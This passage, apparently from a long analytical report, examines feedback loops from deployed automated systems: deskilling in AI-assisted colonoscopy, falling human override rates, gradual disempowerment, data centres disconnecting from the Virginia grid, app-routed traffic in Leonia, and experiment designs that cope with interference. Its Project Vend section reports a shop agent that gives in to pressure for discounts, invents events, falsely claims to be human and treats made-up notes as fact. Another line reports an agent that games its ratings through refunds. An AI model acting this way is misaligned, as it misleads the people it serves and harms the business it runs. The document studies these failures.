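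- *Different patients*: people from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture.
- *Chance*: centres with unusually high rates in one period tend to have lower rates in the next. This could explain why the two best centres fell most, but it is a weaker explanation for a fall at all four.
- *Habit*: Osmani doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed how they worked.

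The results with AI make the workload and patient explanations more plausible. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations with the program on, also below the 28.4 percent from before they had it. Something that affected every examination, such as a fuller schedule, would explain why detection fell both with and without the program. Reduced attention could also explain this, if the program made up for only part of it. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

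The study also exposes a problem with a common way of testing such programs. Comparing only the days with and without AI would suggest that the program raised detection by 2.9 points. But if using the program made doctors less careful on the other days, those days no longer show how doctors would perform if they had never used it. Budzyń and colleagues think this effect, called interference, may have exaggerated the benefit in earlier randomised trials.

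### Norway and Japan

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had a similar program, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The doctors performed 5,013 examinations. The table shows the share in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that needs no laboratory test.

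| Doctors | Before | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with at most 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's results differed significantly from those before it was introduced, so the study found no lasting loss or gain in skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with the Polish estimate of 0.69. A lasting effect as large as the Polish one therefore looks unlikely in Norway, though a smaller one is possible. The result for the less experienced doctors is less certain, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after removal and the whole group was still gaining experience.

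Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study measured doctors while they were still using AI on other days, and suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is removed. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), followed a hospital that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors worked both with and without it for three years, and their detection rate without it did not decline. This makes Pedersen and colleagues' explanation for the conflicting results less convincing. However, the doctors may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could have hidden a small loss.

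Together, these studies show that deskilling is possible, but not that it usually happens. *Reply to Henry and East*, a February 2026 letter by the Japanese researchers, similarly says that the studies differ too much for definitive conclusions. A randomised crossover trial, in which doctors work periods with and without AI in random order, would separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes, such as a busy winter.

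### When fewer overrides look like success

Organisations often have a person check each AI recommendation for mistakes. Basir (2026), in *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, describes how this check could disappear in public agencies that use risk scores. Officials repeatedly defer to the recommendations, and the agency writes that deference into its procedures and then reduces its capacity for review. Basir offers no data, so the full sequence is conjecture, though the individual steps have some support.

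Deferring can be faster and feel safer for the official. Allan Tucker of Brunel University, another expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, notes that someone who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision. Agencies also have reason to value speed. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026) found that US agencies justified their AI systems mostly by efficiency, and only a few inventory entries mentioned fairness. Many of the systems score or flag cases. Even when a person makes the final decision, the score can determine which cases are decided quickly and which get a close look.

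A falling override rate is hard to interpret. Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims a month and its model gets 50 wrong. At first, reviewers correct 40 of these errors and never overrule a correct recommendation. A year later, they correct only 10.

| | First month | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Model's true accuracy | 95% | 95% |
| Recommendations overridden | 4% | 1% |
| Wrong final decisions | 10 | 40 |
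| Model's accuracy if final decisions count as correct | 96% | 99% |

The office now makes four times as many mistakes, but the model's accuracy hasn't changed. If the office measures accuracy against its own final decisions, the model appears to have improved. The override rate would also have fallen to 1 percent if the model had improved to about 12 errors a month and reviewers were as alert as before. A manager who assumes the model improved may move half the reviewers to other work. The remaining reviewers would have less time for each claim and might correct even fewer errors, which would seem to justify further cuts. The office could detect this amplifying feedback by having someone independently check a random sample of claims.

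Human review can also weaken when the model improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets, so the last few errors may be the hardest to catch. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as an AI becomes more accurate. An increase in the volume of work can also outweigh a lower error rate. If AI tools triple the number of applications an agency receives, and better screening halves its error rate, the number of harmful approvals still rises by half.

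The speed of such a decline is much less certain. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models institutions that lose a fixed share of their capacity each year when they delegate decisions. It supports its rates with an experiment in which people's accuracy at correcting AI decisions fell by 10 to 15 percent a month. If that continued for a year, people would keep 14 to 28 percent of their original accuracy. The model's rates are best treated as assumptions. The Norwegian doctors used AI for months without a measurable loss, although finding polyps is a different task from correcting an AI's decisions.

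Basir proposes making the bad outcome impossible to reach through any sequence of permitted steps. For example, an agency might have a rule that it can't process more claims than its reviewers have time to check. Basir is right that targets and later corrections cannot guarantee safety while a path to the bad outcome remains open. But Basir also claims that a system in continuous operation will eventually take such a path. This assumes that the chance of taking it never shrinks towards zero, and an agency whose staff notice the problem early may close the path in time.

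### Rules and training that keep people involved

Some organisations have changed their procedures along with their software. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) describes a tool that helps a court review debt-collection cases. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit, so the court's review may be the only check on a faulty claim. In a simulation, law students with the tool caught more defects than students without it. The court has continued to refine its review criteria, and the developers are adapting the tool to match.

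The newcomers in the simulation worked from an explicit checklist, which may itself have improved their accuracy. The simulation did not test whether they would remain alert after a year. The paper also warns of lock-in, because a court's practices take more work and skill to change once they are built into software.

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) reports on a government unit in Brazil that introduced AI with structured staff training. The unit processed cases 18.2 percent faster in 2024 than in 2023, without producing fewer documents per case. The study estimates that this freed enough time for 352 more cases, and reports that the unit expanded its preventive work more than sevenfold. If so, the unit used the time for work it had previously neglected. But the study has no comparison group, and its evidence that nothing went wrong is an institutional report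 that recorded no AI-related problems, which could also happen if reviewers had stopped looking for errors.

A better measure is the quality of the finished work. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example of a law firm choosing between no AI, AI-generated search suggestions, AI drafts with line-by-line review, and AI drafts with a lighter check. The firm can compare these options by the number of defects in the final documents and the time lawyers spend. It can't estimate the defects from the model's error rate and a fixed rate of human detection, because detection depends on how common errors are, how busy the reviewers are and what incentives they have.

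Other proposals aim to preserve skills. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) recommends that organisations ask, before deployment, what people will stop learning if the system works. They could then require periodic work without AI or rotate staff through review roles. These ideas are untested. The doctors in the Polish study were already doing almost half of their examinations without AI, so if the program did cause the decline there, regular practice was not enough to prevent it.

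Training may need to start with people who have not yet learned the job. Trivedi and colleagues imagine a radiology department where junior doctors learn from images marked by an AI program while senior doctors lose practice. Both groups confirm the program's suggestions, and it learns from these confirmations. This hypothetical example combines Glickman and Sharot's mechanism with the loss of the people who could have corrected the program. In endoscopy, a European professional society has published a curriculum for safe use of AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest prioritising trainees, who benefited most in their study, though they found no sign that the benefit lasted without the AI.

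### Whether institutions need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern from single organisations to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work, which creates an incentive to keep people healthy, educated and fairly cooperative. If AI did most of the work, that incentive would disappear, and deliberate control would weaken too, since a strike has little effect on an employer that does not need the strikers.

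In a benefits office, for example, caseworkers who think a rule is cruel can complain, delay or resign, and the office has to take some notice because it cannot process claims without them. An office that ran on AI would no longer face that pressure, even if every model did exactly what its designers intended.

Kulveit and colleagues note that pay for work has made up about 60 percent of US economic output for over a century, and that consumer spending is about 70 percent of output. They forecast that AI could take over much of the work and therefore much of the income. Households would then have less influence as consumers, unless governments redistributed the money. But a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and the companies earning those profits could use them to influence policy and public opinion. People might stay comfortable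 while losing influence, or eventually struggle to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably.

One objection is that workers replaced by earlier machines found other work and usually became better off. Kulveit and colleagues reply that those machines automated narrow tasks, while AI may compete with people at almost all mental work. Their argument therefore depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including theirs, for assuming that technological progress will continue uninterrupted. If progress stopped while institutions still needed many people, those people would keep some of their leverage.

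People might also notice the change and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that any company or country that held back would be at a competitive disadvantage, and that economic growth could hide the loss of influence. They also note that employers must already follow extensive rules on wages, safety and taxes. Governments can therefore impose costs on all competitors within a country at once. A defender of the thesis could reply that workers won many of these protections when employers needed their labour, and that countries also compete with each other.

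The historical link between needing people and treating them well is also weaker than the thesis may suggest. Slave economies depended on the work of people they brutalised. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things while relying on human work, but argue that this reliance gave people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic needs. Pensioners are harder for their argument to explain, because many democracies support retired people generously without needing their work. Pensioners still have votes, savings and working relatives, so rights and property can evidently protect people who are not needed as workers. No society has tested whether that protection would last if almost no one were needed as a worker.

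## Incident reports from power grids, streets and long-running AI agents

Incident reports describe events that have already happened, often in great detail, whereas the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues forecast has not happened yet. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a feedback loop can occur outside a simulation. It can't show how often the loop occurs, because people rarely write reports about days when nothing went wrong. For example, if a region's power lines have 1,000 short circuits a year and two of them lead to a dangerous loss of demand, someone who reads only those two reports won't know about the other 998 short circuits.

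### Data centres that leave the grid together

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a mechanical failure knocked out a 230-kilovolt power line in Northern Virginia. Nearby data centres disconnected from the grid and switched to backup power. Within about a minute, the grid lost roughly 3,800 megawatts (MW) of demand. PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region, says this was the largest such event in its history.

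The loss came in two waves. A short circuit disturbs the voltage over a wide area until switches isolate the damaged line, and this disturbance made data centres using 2,970 MW disconnect. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which made more data centres, using another 1,099 MW, disconnect. The two waves total 4,069 MW. The 3,800 MW figure may be lower because it is net of increased use by other customers. It matches the fall in PJM's total load, from 99,984 to 96,205 MW.

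This is amplifying feedback. If the first wave caused all of the second, the gain was about 0.37. A third wave at the same gain would have removed another 400 MW, but PJM reported only two waves in its preliminary findings. A data centre stays connected until the voltage crosses a limit and then disconnects completely, so its response is not proportional to the disturbance. The sites that stayed connected may have had wider limits. If the voltage were already close to those limits, the same first wave could cause a larger second one.

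The loss of demand also pushed the grid's frequency to a peak of 60.092 hertz, above the normal 60. Operators reduced generation, and the imbalance between supply and demand returned to its permitted range in nine minutes, within the thirty the rules allow. PJM reports no significant effect on reliability. *Large Load Risk*, from Texas RE, the body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, adds that the frequency spike was visible across the whole eastern grid and that recovery took longer than usual.

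Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that the grid's protective equipment cleared the fault properly, with no stuck breakers. The data centres' equipment apparently also did what its owners had set it to do. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the sites were too sensitive and should have stayed connected through a fault of this kind.

A data centre receives its power through electronic units that monitor the supply and protect the computers. In *Why is NERC so worried about data centers?* (Roberts, 2026), a sponsored podcast, the energy adviser Colin McCormick says these units can disconnect a site in about 20 milliseconds, after fluctuations that grid planners would consider minor. This sensitivity makes sense for each owner because, according to Power Magazine, switching to a battery costs the owner nothing, while losing a rack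 of servers is very expensive. But companies copied the same designs from one campus to the next, so their sites tend to disconnect at the same moment. The German rule that required every solar panel to shut down at 50.2 hertz had the same flaw.

Similar events removed about 1,500 MW each in July 2024 and February 2025. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, describes the July 2024 event in its *Incident Review*. The frequency reached 60.047 hertz, the voltage rose to 7 percent above normal, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting the voltage. According to Power Magazine, NERC counted two data-centre losses of more than 1,000 MW in 2025 and many of more than 100 MW. Such counts are a better guide than a single report to how often these losses happen, but a risk estimate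 would also need the number of faults during which data centres stayed connected.

### NERC's alert of May 2026

NERC had been investigating these losses since 2022. NERC's *Agenda Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026) says planning studies had not predicted them. In September 2025, NERC sent grid companies recommendations and asked about their current practice. The answers showed that the companies generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing sites. Felter's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* summarises the gaps, including poor models, few recordings of how sites behave during disturbances, and little direct contact with site operators.

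Those answers included figures for 33,282 MW of data centres already in operation. For 25,504 MW of this, or 77 percent, modelling tools could not predict how the sites would behave during a disturbance, according to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand*. Some of these sites may be stable and stay connected, but planners can't tell which ones.

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its highest level and only the third it has ever sent. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives the reason: sudden load reductions and large oscillations were occurring within seconds, which left operators little or no time to react. The alert itself, NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), lists seven actions:

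- collect detailed technical data from computing sites and use it in models
- study how much more computing load an area can take before it becomes unstable, and what happens if many sites leave at once
- review a site again when it grows, changes its settings or changes its use
- test new sites before and after they connect
- find and correct weaknesses that make sites drop out after ordinary faults
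- install recorders that capture how each site behaves during a disturbance
- set up direct communication between grid operators and the sites

The third action matters most for feedback because it allows for the original study of a site going out of date. NERC's example is a cryptocurrency mine that becomes an AI training centre. The building and its connection might stay the same, but the site would draw power in a completely different pattern.

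Grid companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and answer the questions that applied to them by 3 August. The 33 questions covered how much work each action would take, whether the company already did it, and if not, whether it planned to start in 2026, 2027, 2028 or later. A company with no plans had to explain why. The seven actions were voluntary, and NERC cannot penalise a company merely for ignoring them.

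The alert also went to the grid companies, not the data centres, which were not yet subject to NERC's standards. On 16 July, six days before the Virginia event, the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards by the end of the year. PJM says these will not specify which disturbances a site must stay connected through; NERC expects to add such requirements in 2027. The draft rules would register only sites of at least 50 MW. A hundred 40 MW sites with identical settings would each fall below that threshold, although together they could remove more demand than the grid lost in July.

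### Load from AI and decisions by AI

In Virginia, protective equipment with preset limits, not an AI system, disconnected the load, and it would have done so whatever the computers were processing. AI matters here mainly because it adds to the amount of computing in one place. AI's share of the July loss is unknown, because NERC's category of "computational load" also includes cryptocurrency mining and ordinary data-centre work, and PJM attributes the loss to data centres in general.

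AI training can cause swings in power demand even when the grid has no fault. Doug Bryan, McCormick's colleague, explains in the podcast that processors draw much more power in some stages of training than in others. These swings don't involve any decision about the grid. An AI system would be making such decisions if it scheduled training according to electricity prices, as the simulated household batteries did with their charging.

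The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, replied to the alert that data centres can benefit the grid by encouraging companies to build new power stations. It asked NERC to recognise the technical limits of data-centre equipment and not to single out one industry. New power stations do not solve the problem of many sites disconnecting at once, because the sudden loss of demand leaves the grid with too much generation. The argument about equipment is stronger, because a site that stays connected through every disturbance might damage its computers. NERC allowed for this in the alert and asked for improvements only up to what the equipment can withstand. Other industries have also been treated this way. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants that disconnected during minor disturbances, and approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019.

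NERC (2026) says that data centres in Virginia and Texas have "responded to, and amplified, grid instability". The July event supports this, since the first wave caused a voltage rise that led to the second. The event does not show that such a loop could black out a region, because the grid absorbed the loss. Estimating how much more it could absorb would require the models that NERC considers inadequate.

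### Leonia closes its streets

Leonia, New Jersey, is a town of about 9,000 people near the George Washington Bridge, which carries motorway traffic into Manhattan. When the motorway backed up, navigation apps sent drivers through the town's residential streets. In December 2017, the New York Times reported that Leonia's police chief blamed the apps for a sharp increase in through traffic and that residents sometimes had trouble getting out of their driveways.

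In January 2018, the town closed about 60 streets during morning and evening rush hours to drivers who had no business there. Residents hung yellow tags in their cars, and anyone else risked a $200 fine. A closure like this can work through navigation apps as well as the police, because once a company marks a street as closed, its app stops offering that street and drivers who would have used it never consider it.

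Some shop owners complained that the closures were losing them customers, and a woman from a neighbouring town sued. In August 2018, a New Jersey judge struck down the rules because Leonia had not obtained approval from the state's transport department. The ruling was about the town's authority, so it did not settle whether the closures had reduced traffic or only moved it to the next town.

Leonia is good evidence that app-directed traffic can become serious enough for a town to change its laws, but weaker evidence of how much traffic the apps caused. This is because commuters had long known about shortcuts to the bridge, and nobody could observe the same rush hour without the apps. The simulations of Florence, Milan and Rome could make that comparison, but they held the road network fixed. They therefore left out the kind of feedback that occurred in Leonia, where the people affected tried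 to change the network itself.

### An AI shopkeeper and its customers

In 2025, the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, helped set up the trial, called Project Vend. The shop consisted mainly of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, searched for suppliers and talked to customers on the office messaging system, while people did the physical work. Claudius kept notes on things like its cash balance because the full history of the business was too long for the model to read at once.

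Claudius was competent at finding suppliers for unusual products, but it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense metal, others wanted one too. It stocked up on metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid.

Customers soon learned that they could get discounts by asking. Claudius gave out discount codes, let people use them to renegotiate prices, and handed over some items for free. It also offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were almost all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, Claudius announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. Each concession gave other employees a reason to ask, so later customers became more demanding. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing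 to agree.

Claudius's notes also came to include an event that never happened. At the end of March, Claudius invented a conversation with a person who did not exist, then claimed to be human and promised to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Its notes later described a meeting, which never took place, where Anthropic's security staff told it that someone had altered it as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to staff and went back to normal. The false record happened to help, but as with the harmful memories in the self-modifying agents, the agent had written something down and later treated it as fact.

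### Procedures that helped in the second phase

Anthropic reported on a second phase in December 2025. The agent used newer versions of Claude and had better tools, including a customer database and stock records that showed what each item had cost. The shop expanded to New York and London, and money-losing weeks became rare.

Claudius had tended to answer requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, it had to follow a procedure and check both before replying, which Anthropic found to be one of the most useful changes. Prices rose and waiting times grew longer, but the promises became more realistic. A checklist like this stops a persuasive customer from getting an immediate answer based only on the conversation.

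Supervision by another agent was less successful. Anthropic added a chief executive agent called Seymour Cash, also running on Claude, to set targets and approve exceptions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but refunds and store credit increased, and Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A supervisor that shares the agent's tendency to please is a weak check, much as the second copy of GPT-3.5 was a poor judge of the essays it had helped to revise.

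Staff still found ways to exploit the business. One employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions later at a price fixed in advance. Both agents responded favorably until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures trading. In a separate trial at the Wall Street Journal, reporters persuaded the shopkeeper to give its stock away and used forged company documents to undermine its chief executive. That shop ended more than $1,000 in debt.

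These trials show that customers can learn an agent's weaknesses over days or weeks and that the agent may not adapt quickly enough. They are a poor guide to how an agent would do in an ordinary shop, because many of the customers were AI researchers or journalists who enjoyed testing the system. They also don't show how much the procedures helped, because Anthropic changed the models and tools in the same phase. A better test would run the new model in two similar offices and use the checking procedure in only one.

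Companies can also interrupt a long-running system and bring it back. OpenAI did this with a model it was using internally, according to its July 2026 account.

### How far the comparison goes

In all three settings, a response that made sense in a single case caused trouble when many people or machines were involved. A data centre that protects its servers, an app that finds one driver a faster road, and a shopkeeper that pleases one customer with a discount could each do well when tested alone. Trouble starts when a hundred data centres have the same settings, a thousand drivers get the same advice, or customers tell each other how they got a discount.

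The speed of a feedback loop determines who can interrupt it. There was no time to telephone the Virginia data centres between the voltage disturbance and the disconnections, so the remedy has to be built into the equipment beforehand. Leonia had months to respond, but its remedy needed the state's permission. Anthropic could change its shopkeeping agent's instructions at any time, and it owned both the agent and the office.

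The role of AI differs even more. Claudius made the bad decisions itself, and its notes affected later ones. The navigation apps calculated routes, but drivers chose to follow them. In Virginia, AI was at most one reason the data centres used so much power. A regulator who treated all three as failures of AI decision-making would look for a fault in the models at the Virginia sites, but the settings that need to change are in the power supplies.

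The evidence is also uneven. PJM has measurements taken every few seconds, while the evidence from Leonia is largely what officials and residents observed. Anthropic has a detailed record of its agent's messages, but it ran the trial, made the model and employed the customers.

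## What a one-shot evaluation leaves out, and designs that catch it

A one-shot evaluation predicts how a deployed system will do only if five assumptions hold. Earlier sections contain a counterexample to each:

- *The data stay the same.* A hospital model's predictions can prevent or bring about the outcomes it predicts, so its old test records no longer describe its patients.
- *Units do not affect one another.* A cruise control that overshoots slightly behind one car can turn a 6 mph slow-down into one of 25 mph over a line of seven.
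- *Effects appear at once.* In the 2020 version of the German petrol study, margins began to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted pricing software.
- *The adoption rate does not matter.* In simulated heavy traffic in Rome, most navigation services cut emissions at low adoption rates and raised them at high ones.
- *The system stays as tested.* A customer-service agent that saved its experiences was stable for 50 rounds, but by round 60 it was using refunds to get high ratings.

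How much a false assumption matters depends on the loop's gain. If an amplifying loop has a gain of 0.05, a test that leaves out the loop misses 5 percent of the eventual effect, which few operators would notice. At a gain of 0.5, the test misses half of the eventual effect.

### A shortcut that saves 13 minutes

The example of a single shortcut shows how interference misleads a trial. Suppose a main road always takes 25 minutes, and a shortcut takes 10 + 20*x* minutes when a share *x* of drivers uses it. At first nobody knows about the shortcut. A navigation company then sends a random 10 percent of drivers down it, and they take 12 minutes, which is 13 minutes less than on the main road.

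| Share of drivers on the shortcut | Time on the shortcut | Saving compared with the main road | Average for all drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 min | 13 min | 23.7 min |
| 37.5% | 17.5 min | 7.5 min | 22.2 min |
| 75% | 25 min | none | 25 min |
| 100% | 30 min | 5 min lost | 30 min |

The trial measures the 13-minute saving correctly, but the shortcut saves that much only while nine in ten drivers stay off it. If the company sent everyone to the shortcut, the trip would take 30 minutes, longer than before anyone knew about it. If drivers chose freely, they would keep switching until 75 percent used the shortcut. Both roads would then take 25 minutes, so the shortcut would save no time.

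The average for all drivers is 25 − 15*x* + 20*x*² minutes, which is lowest at *x* = 0.375. At that point, every driver on the main road could save 7.5 minutes by switching, so the company could keep the average there only by sending most drivers on the slower route. A large saving per user doesn't mean a low average, because the saving is largest when almost nobody uses the shortcut.

### Whole towns and whole days

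Researchers can reduce interference with *cluster randomisation*, which puts people who affect each other in the same group. Suppose 40 towns have identical roads, and the company sends every driver to the shortcut in 20 towns chosen at random. Trips take 30 minutes in those towns and 25 in the others, so the trial reveals the five-minute loss. The estimate is less precise, though, because the company has only 40 units to compare however many people live in them, and roadworks in two or three towns could hide a small effect. The trial also misses effects that cross town boundaries, such as those caused by commuters.

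A company with only one town could turn the advice on for everyone on randomly chosen days and off on the rest, a design called a *switchback*. As in the cooling plant trial, though, one day may affect the next. If half the drivers remember the shortcut and use it on days without advice, the average trip takes 22.5 minutes on those days and 30 on days with advice. The company would then estimate a loss of 7.5 minutes when the true loss is 5. Longer periods reduce this carryover but leave fewer periods to compare.

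Online shops have the same difficulty. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a customer who sees a product under one recommender and buys it after the shop has switched to another. Companies may also not accept switchbacks because they expose a large share of users to an untested system at once, if only briefly.

### More than one adoption rate

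Comparing 0 with 100 percent adoption would lead the company to abandon the shortcut, although moderate use would help. A *saturation design* gives different towns different adoption rates. With ten towns at each rate, trips would average 23.7 minutes at 10 percent adoption, 22.2 at 40 percent, 24.3 at 70 percent and 30 at 100 percent, so the company would learn roughly which rate is best. The drawback is that each average would come from only ten towns.

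In a *staged rollout*, a company increases the share of users who have the system in steps. This takes little extra work, since many companies already release software this way, and the company can stop if results get worse. But the steps happen at different times, so the effect of a school holiday could be mistaken for an effect of adoption. Short steps also miss slow effects. A company that starts at 1 percent of users and doubles the share every two weeks will reach everyone in 14 weeks, long before a delay like the one in the petrol study has passed.

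Simulation can estimate results at adoption rates that nobody has tried. Trials at 10 and 20 percent adoption give times of 12 and 14 minutes, and a straight line through them correctly predicts 30 minutes at full adoption. If the shortcut ended at a traffic light that could handle only half the town's cars, the two trials would give the same line, but the queue at the light would make the actual time at full adoption much longer than predicted. A simulation fitted to field data therefore needs checking against other field data, preferably from a higher adoption rate.

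### Holding some people or places back

A *holdout* is a group or period deliberately left without the system. Keeping one for months can reveal effects that a short trial would miss. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment in which a comparison group revealed such effects from a campaign on a short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform targeted a randomly chosen group of users with videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. During the campaign week, this group's late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and its total use by 2.18 percent, compared with other users. Use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

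The researchers think this happened because the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. The campaign showed them more, they watched it, and the recommender learned to keep offering it. The users' feeds shifted towards related content afterwards, which supports this explanation, although some users may simply have developed a new interest. An evaluation that ended with the campaign would have missed weeks of extra use.

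A system still affects its holdout group indirectly. If a navigation company leaves 5 percent of drivers without its app for a year, those drivers still use roads that the other 95 percent have made busier or quieter. Withholding the app from a whole town avoids most of this problem. Either way, some people go without a possible benefit, which is hard to justify for sepsis alerts that doctors already trust. The operator also has to maintain the old system, or the comparison will increasingly overstate the new one's benefit.

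### Competing models that learn from each other

Companies often compare two recommenders in an *A/B test*, which randomly assigns each user to one of them. If both models retrain on everyone's clicks, each learns from data the other produced. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call the resulting error *symbiosis bias* in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They point out that a good test has to keep the feedback loop between a model and its own later data, which will still exist after launch, and break the loop between the two models, which will disappear when the company drops one of them.

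In a simulation by Brennan and colleagues, 100 users chose from a list that grew to 1,000 items, and four recommenders were tested in pairs. In the worst cases, the ordinary A/B test overstated almost tenfold how often users would accept a model's recommendations. The evidence from a real platform is less direct. In one test, users in some countries got more recommendations of newly published content. Users elsewhere also watched more of it, especially in countries with similar tastes. Leakage through shared training data would cause this pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that their analysis does not firmly establish the cause.

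Sharing data between the models in a test can even make the worse one win. Li and colleagues analyse a *greedy* algorithm, which always picks the option with the best record so far. On its own, it can get stuck with a poor option after some early bad luck. When it shares data with an algorithm that sometimes tries other options, it learns from those attempts without taking the losses from the ones that fail, so it scores higher. A company that then launched only the greedy algorithm would lose the other algorithm's data, which made it successful in the test. However, if the worse algorithm is worse because it experiments too much, sharing data does not change which one wins.

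Li and colleagues propose using a staged rollout to detect the problem. As a company moves more users to the apparently better algorithm, the average result across all users should improve. If it gets worse, the algorithm's apparent advantage may have depended on its competitor. A staged rollout would also reveal the problem with the shortcut. When half of all drivers take it, the shortcut is five minutes faster than the main road, but raising the share to 75 percent lengthens the average trip from 22.5 to 25 minutes. A seasonal drop in demand could also worsen the average result, so a decline justifies investigation but doesn't prove that the algorithm is at fault.

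### The cost of keeping the groups apart

A more obvious solution is to train each model only on its own users' data. But models trained on less data usually perform worse, and if the groups differ in size, the model with fewer users is affected more. A new model with 5 percent of users would have a nineteenth as much training data as the other model. The company can make the two groups equal and leave everyone else out of the comparison, but both models will still have less data than the chosen model would have after launch.

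*BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise in live advertising auctions at the researchers' company, Dable. A bidding model gets a training record only when it wins an auction, so the records depend on which ad it chose and how much it bid. The filter runs the old model's records through the new model and keeps those where the new model would have made a similar choice. Suppose the filter allows the new model's bid to be up to 10 percent lower than the old model's. If the old model won with a bid of 10 cents and the new one would have bid 8, the filter drops the record, because the new model might have lost.

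In the live test, on measures such as click rates, models trained on filtered records stayed closer to an interference-free model than models trained on all the records or only their own. The best tolerance varied with the setting, so other companies would have to tune it themselves. The filter deals only with training data, so two models that spend the same advertiser's budget would still interfere with each other.

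Platforms that host user-made videos can run tests that separate creators as well as viewers, so that each group sees videos only from its own set of creators. *The Price of Isolation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of this separation at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, by treating every group identically. With 10 percent of viewers in a group, cutting the share of creators available to them from 70 to 10 percent reduced the time they spent on unfamiliar content by 12.3 percent. In a smaller group, with 2 percent of viewers and creators, the reduction was 29.8 percent. The effect on the whole feed was about ten times smaller, but tests of this kind are usually about unfamiliar content.

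The likely reason is that the best match among a few videos is worse than the best among many. A larger platform may reduce this loss without eliminating it. In one version of the model, where match quality follows an exponential distribution, keeping a tenth of 1,000 videos lowers the expected quality of the best match by 31 percent, and keeping a tenth of a million lowers it by 16 percent. If outstanding matches are more common than that distribution implies, the loss approaches 1 − *p*^(1/α) as the platform grows, where *p* is the share of videos kept and a smaller α means more outstanding matches. With *p* = 0.1 and α = 10, the loss is about 21 percent on any large platform.

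The separated groups lose about equally, so comparing them can be fair, but the result describes a platform with less to watch. Shen and colleagues fitted their model to one experiment, and its prediction was consistent with the result of another, which is the kind of check a fitted simulation needs. They recommend estimating the loss before a test begins. Separation may still be worthwhile, since they also cite a method for advertising tests whose developers found interference errors of up to 230 percent of the true effect, which could make a gain look like a loss.

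### Choosing a design in advance

A company has to choose an experiment design before it knows which kind of interference it will face. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (Shekhar and Howard, 2026) scores six designs under 81 combinations of possible interference and picks the one whose worst score is best. The score includes bias, precision, carryover and running costs.

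Shekhar and Howard tried the method on public datasets with simulated interference added. It selected ordinary randomisation of users for an advertising dataset, switchbacks for one recommendation dataset, and cluster randomisation for another. These choices partly reflect the weights they assigned, which counted bias more than twice as much as running costs. A hospital and an advertising company could reasonably use different weights and choose different designs for the same kind of interference.

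### What logs can and cannot establish

Once a system is in full use, its operator usually relies on logs. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often misread records kept for monitoring or legal compliance as data collected to compare systems. Its main example is self-driving cars. Companies testing them in California had to report *disengagements*, occasions when the self-driving system stopped controlling the car, and US regulators collect crash reports.

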